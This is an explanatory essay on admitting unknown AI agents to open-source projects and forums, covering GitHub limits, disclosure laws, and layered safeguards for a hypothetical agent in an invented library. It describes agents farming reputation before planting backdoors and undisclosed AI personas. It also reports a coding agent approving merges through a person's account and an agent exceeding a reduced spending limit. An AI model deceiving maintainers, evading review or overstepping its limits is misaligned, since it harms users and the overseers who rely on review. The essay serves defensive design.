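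GitHub leaves most decisions to the maintainers who run each project. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* explains that AI has made contributions easy to produce but no easier to review. Maintainers can now accept pull requests only from established collaborators or turn them off, and they can temporarily limit what certain users may do. GitHub is also considering a setting that would let a project refuse any pull request that doesn't refer to an issue (a recorded problem or proposal).

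These limits work whether or not anyone can tell that a contributor is software. They would have slowed Kai Gritun, an AI that sent pull requests to 95 repositories without disclosing on GitHub that it was one. They would do much less to stop someone like Jia Tan, who had become a collaborator long before publishing the backdoor. GitHub has made the restrictions optional because it accepts that they can fall hardest on honest first-time contributors.

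The code project Ghostty is going further by moving to contributions by invitation. Its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, has built a tool called Vouch that admits only people whom trusted maintainers have vouched for. GitHub also wants to give more visible credit for work other than code, such as sorting bug reports. That would help maintainers notice useful newcomers but also give farmers another kind of record to build. GitHub's terms of service already allow machine accounts if a human sets each one up and takes responsibility for what it does.

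### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers transparency, began to apply on 2 August 2026. Companies that supply AI systems meant to deal directly with people must design them so that people know, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. This rule does not apply where that would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Suppliers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The EU gave suppliers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

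The duty to reveal that a system is AI falls mainly on suppliers. OpenAI, for example, must consider how a Dot introduces itself when it emails a stranger in France. An operator who modifies a downloaded model to run false personas can remove any disclosure the supplier built in. The operator may then have legal duties of their own, but the authorities would have to identify the operator to enforce them.

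California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about a message's content, if the purpose is to sell them something or influence their vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law defines a bot as an account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, automated, so it may not cover an account that a person partly runs.

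California's law may also apply too late to stop reputation farming. An undisclosed bot that spends a year giving free advice about film, or fixing free software, is not selling anything or seeking votes, so it would probably break the law only when it started to use the trust it had earned.

### Making it worthwhile to declare

Disclosure rules mostly affect honest operators, because they are the ones who comply. The bookkeeper would label tallybot, since a fine or a ban could damage her business. Someone who plans to steal $10,800 already risks prosecution for fraud, so a penalty for a missing label adds little. A label wouldn't have protected lensgarden's buyers either, because a shop that openly uses software can still take payment for cameras that don't exist.

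Declaring also has a cost. Readers may ignore a labelled account, and a software project may reject AI-written code without looking at it. An operator who considers only their own interest will declare if:

B + qP > L

Here B is the benefit of declaring, L is the operator's loss from the label, q is the chance that the site discovers an undeclared bot, and P is the operator's loss if it does. Suppose a label costs a small business $20 a month in lost sales. The site finds 10% of undeclared bots each month, and being found costs the operator $100. The expected penalty is $10 a month, so declaring is worthwhile only if it brings benefits worth more than $10 a month. The site could double the penalty instead, but that would also double it for people wrongly flagged.

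A covert political persona's influence depends on passing for an ordinary citizen, so L is nearly everything the account is worth. No reasonable benefit would persuade its operator to declare it. Platforms can realistically aim to persuade the honest majority, which leaves fewer accounts for the detector to examine.

A site could encourage honest operators to declare their agents by exempting those agents from tests of humanity, which an agent can't honestly pass, letting them make requests faster, and contacting the principal before suspending them. A software project could give declared agents a separate queue and a list of small jobs that its maintainers want done, so that a good patch would get a review. Operators also need to know in advance that declaring won't lead to a ban. Otherwise the first honest operators to come forward will be the easiest to remove, and the rest will keep quiet.

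Farmers will claim these benefits too, so a site needs to choose benefits it can safely give them. Faster access to public pages and a place in a review queue are fairly safe. A label doesn't justify permission to publish software releases or take $900 payments, which would be unsafe to give a farmer.

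## How could these safeguards work together when an unknown agent arrives?

Suppose an AI agent called fernpatch offers to fix a bug in Almanac, an invented open-source library that converts dates between time zones. Almanac's three volunteer maintainers have never heard of fernpatch, and the programs that depend on the library have about 20,000 users. A patient reputation farmer's record can look the same as an honest contributor's, so limiting fernpatch's *value at risk* is more practical than studying its record. Value at risk is the most harm an agent could do with its present permissions before somebody stops it.

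### A $50 limit

Small purchases are the easier case. If building a trusted account costs a farmer $50, a marketplace can make farming unprofitable by limiting what the account could gain before discovery to less than $50. Suppose the site lets a new seller hold at most $45 in payments for orders that buyers haven't yet confirmed. A farmer who takes the money and disappears has spent $50 to get $45. An honest seller of $4 lens caps can still have eleven orders open at once.

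The limit has to apply to the total an account can take before discovery. A $45 limit per sale would fail if buyers took ten days to complain, because a farmer making one sale a day could collect $450. The farmer could also collect $450 if ten sites accepted the same record and each allowed $45. The site also has to keep its estimate of the farmer's costs up to date, because if AI cuts the cost of building an account to $5, a $45 limit leaves a profit of $40.

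This approach fails for Almanac, because one accepted change reaches all 20,000 users with the next release. If a backdoor earned the farmer just $1 per user, the gain would be $20,000, or 400 times the cost of the account. The maintainers can't limit that gain by accepting only a small fraction of a change, and few honest volunteers would do $20,000 worth of work before being allowed to fix a bug. The users' losses could also be far larger than the farmer's gain, and a spy may not care about profit. Almanac therefore needs an independent review of every change before publishing it, however good the contributor's record is.

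### Controls that must exist beforehand

Reid and colleagues' study for the Australian government sorts defences into four types. *Prevention controls* make a failure less likely, and *recovery controls* detect one that is under way and limit the damage. *Assurance activities* test whether those controls work. *Foundational controls* provide the infrastructure that the others need, such as identity systems and shared logs.

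The study also distinguishes three settings: one organisation controls every agent, several organisations agree on common rules, or agents meet in an open environment with no common authority. Fernpatch's case is closest to the last, although GitHub's accounts and terms provide some common rules. For open environments, Reid and colleagues advise organisations to treat unknown agents as untrusted and limit how much they risk on each one.

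In one example, an agent checks the reputation of an unknown agent that has used a Sybil attack to generate fake praise, which hides any real warning. The foundational controls are limiting each person to one root credential and linking every agent to its principal. Statistical detection of suspicious clusters is a recovery control. Maintainers can suspend a suspicious account in a minute, but the identity system has to be in place before an attack begins.

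Security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. That is roughly 88 agents per person, so the number of agents that agree on something there would be a poor guide to how many people do.

These foundational controls would not stop a farmer who has a real principal and does real work. Reid and colleagues discuss that case separately as "last-mile betrayal". The controls they suggest for it include human approval for irreversible or high-value actions and a period in which either side can cancel. They present these controls as options to choose from and do not test how well any combination works.

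### From first contact to wider access

Almanac's maintainers could admit fernpatch in six steps.

| Step and decision | Evidence needed | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the principal: who answers for fernpatch? | A person's signature on a contributor agreement | Accept a bug report but no code |
| Grant narrow permissions: what may it touch? | The signed agreement | Allow comments only |
| Check the work: should this change go in? | Tests, an explanation and an independent review | Maintainers write their own fix |
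| Widen access: what has it earned? | Months of useful work under the same principal | Keep the present permissions |
| Watch for changes: is this still the same agent doing the same work? | Its current model, owner and tasks | Return to narrow permissions |
| Revoke: should it lose access? | A credible sign of harm | Suspend it while someone investigates |

**Identifying the principal.** AutoGPT, an open-source project that receives many contributions from agents, already has a version of this step. According to GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, contributors must sign a legal agreement through a web browser, which is currently difficult for agents. If nobody signs within a week, the project closes the pull request and explains how to reopen it. This brings a person into the process but doesn't establish who that person is, and it will work less well as agents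 get better at using their owners' logins. This check is enough for a small fix that a maintainer will review anyway.

Asking for a responsible human is already common. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classified 281 open-source AI policies and found that 67.3% require a high level of human involvement. Another 14.9% forbid AI in code contributions, while 43.4% explicitly hold the human contributor accountable.

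**Granting narrow permissions.** Fernpatch should work on its own copy of the code and propose changes, but not be able to alter Almanac itself. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, has similar restrictions. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* describes a sandbox with firewalled internet access, and Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* adds that the agent can access only the repository it is working in.

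A change can do harm before anyone accepts it if the project runs it automatically. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* warns that a project's automated workflows may have access to secrets, so by default the workflows don't run on Copilot's changes until a person approves.

The maintainers can also limit how much of their time fernpatch takes up. In June, GitHub (2026) introduced a setting that caps how many pull requests an outsider can have open in a repository. According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, requests from a user's agents count towards that user's cap. The cap would hardly have affected Kai Gritun, because it sent only one request to most of the 95 repositories it targeted. GitHub is exploring controls that work across repositories.

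AutoGPT requires tests to cover 80% of its backend code. Its pull request form also asks for a test plan, worded to prompt agents to load instructions for running the program and trying out the change. The project now rarely receives code that doesn't work. But someone planting a backdoor will make sure the tests pass, so a person still needs to look for problems the tests don't cover.

Reviewers already seem to be more cautious when the stakes are higher. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with code review experience. If the automated tests passed, 86.2% said they would probably accept a low-risk clean-up from a human without further explanation, and 73.6% said the same for one from an AI. For security-sensitive code, the figures were 8.4% and 5.4%. The type of change mattered much more than whether a human or an AI had written it.

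An approval from a second account is not always an independent review. GitHub doesn't count an approval from the person who asked Copilot for a change, so one person can't both request the change and provide the required approval. But *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examined 263 merges at a financial technology company, all with a recorded approval from someone other than the author, and in 71 of them a coding agent had submitted the only approval through a person's account. Almanac should choose the reviewer itself and record which person made the decision. An AI reviewer can help, though it may miss the same problems as fernpatch if both run on the same model.

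*Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) proposes that a project accept a stranger's knowledge of a problem instead of their code. The project would check that knowledge and have its own trusted agent write the code. A backdoor hidden in fernpatch's code would then never enter Almanac. Maintainers would still need to recognise bad advice, such as a suggestion to remove a security check to make the program faster.

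**Widening access.** After six months of useful fixes, a project might let fernpatch have ten open pull requests instead of two, and let it label bug reports. GitHub plans to let contributors bypass the cap on open pull requests automatically if they have an earlier accepted change, an old account or membership of an organisation. A reputation farmer could acquire all three, but could then only take up more of the reviewers' time, so these signals are good enough for deciding who can bypass the cap.

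They are not good enough for permission to publish. Two maintainers should approve each release, and neither fernpatch nor its principal should hold the publishing key. Almanac could also send each release to 40 users first. This would limit the farmer's initial gain to $40, at $1 per user. The trial helps only if someone finds the problem before the release reaches everyone else. The XZ Utils backdoor took weeks to find, so a three-day trial would probably have missed it.

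If fernpatch gets a new model or owner, or starts a different kind of task, the maintainers should narrow its permissions until it has proved itself again. They also need to check its permissions each time it acts. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent whose principal reduced its spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent had checked the limit only at the start, so it agreed to a purchase above the new limit.

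**Revoking access.** Any one maintainer should be able to suspend fernpatch immediately, but a permanent ban should need a second opinion. Almanac controls its own permissions, so it can do this without waiting for whoever issued fernpatch's credential. Telling everyone else is harder because, as Reid and colleagues point out, decentralised identity systems have no reliable way to announce that a credential is no longer valid. Current systems use credentials that expire quickly, which is inconvenient for agents that run for months. Maintainers can also forget what they have authorised. AutoGPT's team found that every tool it had tried and abandoned was still authorised.

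### After a betrayal

Suppose fernpatch has 60 accepted changes when a maintainer finds a backdoor in the latest release. The maintainers suspend fernpatch, withdraw the release and warn users. They then have to recheck the other 59 changes, which would take about 30 hours at half an hour each. They could start with the code that builds releases or handles passwords, and remove anything they can't check soon. A complete history makes this easier, and GitHub plans to let maintainers archive unwanted pull requests instead of deleting them.

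The maintainers should also look at the accounts fernpatch endorsed, the accounts that endorsed it, and any other agents its principal runs. These connections are only leads, because a reputation farmer tries to win the trust of honest people.

Vouch, the tool that the Ghostty project uses to admit contributors, also offers an experimental way to share warnings. A project keeps a text file of the people it has vouched for or "denounced", and other projects can choose to use that list, according to *Vouch* (mitchellh, 2026). If Almanac denounced fernpatch, those projects could block it before it did any harm, but a false accusation would spread just as quickly. Each project makes its own rules about whom to denounce, according to Willison's *Vouch* (2026). The label could therefore mean a backdoor in one project and a careless patch in another. A useful warning would describe what happened,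 link to the evidence and expire unless someone renewed it. A project receiving it could then investigate before deciding on a ban.

Projects can share approvals too, but these are easier to farm. *Show HN* (rosslazer) describes an index that combines many projects' Vouch files into one score, giving popular projects more weight. The next step is to let Vouch use the index to approve contributors automatically. A farmer could then earn approval from a lenient project and use it at a strict one. That is tolerable if approval only lets someone propose a change that a maintainer will review.

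Cooperation between platforms is less developed. Reid and colleagues recommend sharing incident reports, but they found that no standards body had brought the operators together to plan a joint response. The legal protection for an operator that halts other people's agents is also unclear.

Existing examples of appeals mostly concern rejected work. AutoGPT tells contributors how to reopen a closed request, and Rahman and colleagues argue that such rules can be fair if they explain what is missing. An accusation of bad faith needs a fuller process, especially because detectors produce many false alarms. Fernpatch's principal should see the evidence and be able to respond to it in front of a maintainer who did not make the accusation. If the appeal succeeds, Almanac should correct every warning it sent. Keeping fernpatch suspended during the appeal limits the risk, though it delays an honest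 principal.

The signed agreement gives Almanac's users someone to pursue, but they may not recover much money. Open-source licences usually disclaim liability, and few volunteers could pay for losses across 20,000 users. Reid and colleagues leave it to lawyers and regulators to work out how existing law applies to agents.

A principal could buy insurance against damage its agent causes. If fernpatch had a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $2 million in damage, the expected loss would be $200 a year, before the insurer's costs. But insurers have few past cases from which to estimate that chance. Policies also usually exclude harm that the policyholder causes deliberately, so insurance would cover fernpatch's honest mistakes better than it would cover reputation farming. A bond could cover both if its issuer paid the victims and then recovered the money from the principal. Either option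 would suit a company that sells an agent's services more than it would suit a student who fixes bugs for free.

### A patient farmer and an honest newcomer

Suppose fernpatch's principal is a reputation farmer with a genuine registered company. The company signs the agreement, and fernpatch does excellent work for a year before submitting a backdoor. It passes every check on its identity and record. A Reddit commenter quoted in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) claims that some people are already building realistic GitHub profiles for attacks like this, but the comment is a warning, not a documented case.

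Stopping the attack now depends on the reviewers. If two reviewers each have a 70% chance of spotting the backdoor, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 9% of the time. A successful attack would earn the farmer $20,000, so an attempt that cost $50 to prepare brings in $1,800 on average. Review removes most of the expected profit, but the attack is still worth trying. A penalty of more than about $1,900 for each failed attempt would make it unprofitable, provided the maintainers could show that the backdoor was deliberate. A well-made backdoor can look like an honest mistake, and a government attacker may be willing to pay the penalty.

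The design also assumes that Almanac has enough reviewers. XZ Utils had only one maintainer when Jia Tan arrived. A project in that position could delay risky changes until it finds a reviewer, or ask a company that depends on its software to lend one.

Now suppose the principal is a student with no history who runs fernpatch on a laptop. The student signs the agreement and submits one small fix with good tests. The maintainers can accept it that week, because none of the first three steps requires a record. This matches what reviewers told Rahman and colleagues about what makes a newcomer's AI-written contribution credible: 82.4% gave a lot of weight to a professional response to feedback, 81.2% to evidence of testing, and only 23.4% to an active GitHub profile. An agent can supply good tests and polite replies too, so these signals show whether a contribution is worth reviewing, not whether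 its author is honest.

Reviewers may not act as they say. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) suggests that a contributor's reputation does affect whether projects accept agent-written changes. Newcomers also seem to be having a harder time getting changes accepted. Afroz and colleagues estimated that the 2025 acceptance rate for one-time contributors' pull requests across 294 repositories was 18.18% lower than earlier trends predicted. Worse submissions, stricter maintainers or both could explain the difference. Almanac's design doesn't require a track record from the student, but it can't give the maintainers more time to read the student's work.

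### A forum instead of a code project

If fernpatch joined a parenting forum, the moderators could not set a $50 limit, because nobody knows what changing a parent's mind about vaccines is worth. They also could not review every post before it appeared without making conversation very slow.

A forum could limit reach instead of money. Fernpatch could reply in ordinary discussions from its first day, but the forum would not recommend its posts widely or let it send private messages to hundreds of strangers. If the forum could identify an agent's principal, all of that principal's agents would share one vote. Actions with a large reach would need a moderator's approval whatever the account's record, as releases do at Almanac. These might include pinning a post, buying an advertisement or renaming a group with thousands of followers. Requiring approval for renaming would have delayed the Russian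 operators who renamed their Hungarian Pages before the election.

Reach is an imperfect measure of how much harm an agent could do, since a single private message can persuade someone to send their savings to a stranger. Separate scores for each kind of activity would help, so that an agent can't earn permission to sell things or ask for money by giving good advice.

Revocation also achieves less on a forum than it does for Almanac, which can withdraw a release and tell users to install the previous version. A forum can delete fernpatch's posts and recount its votes, but people will still remember what they read. It could send a correction to everyone who saw a false claim, but some will ignore it, and those who changed their minds may not remember why.

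Independent review is harder too, because moderators may disagree about a political argument for the same reasons as everyone else, while programmers who run the same code usually agree on whether it works. Moderators can judge conduct more reliably, such as whether one principal is posing as fifteen unconnected parents. But people who sincerely share an unusual opinion can also look coordinated, so a forum that suspends accounts for appearing coordinated needs an appeals process at least as much as Almanac does.
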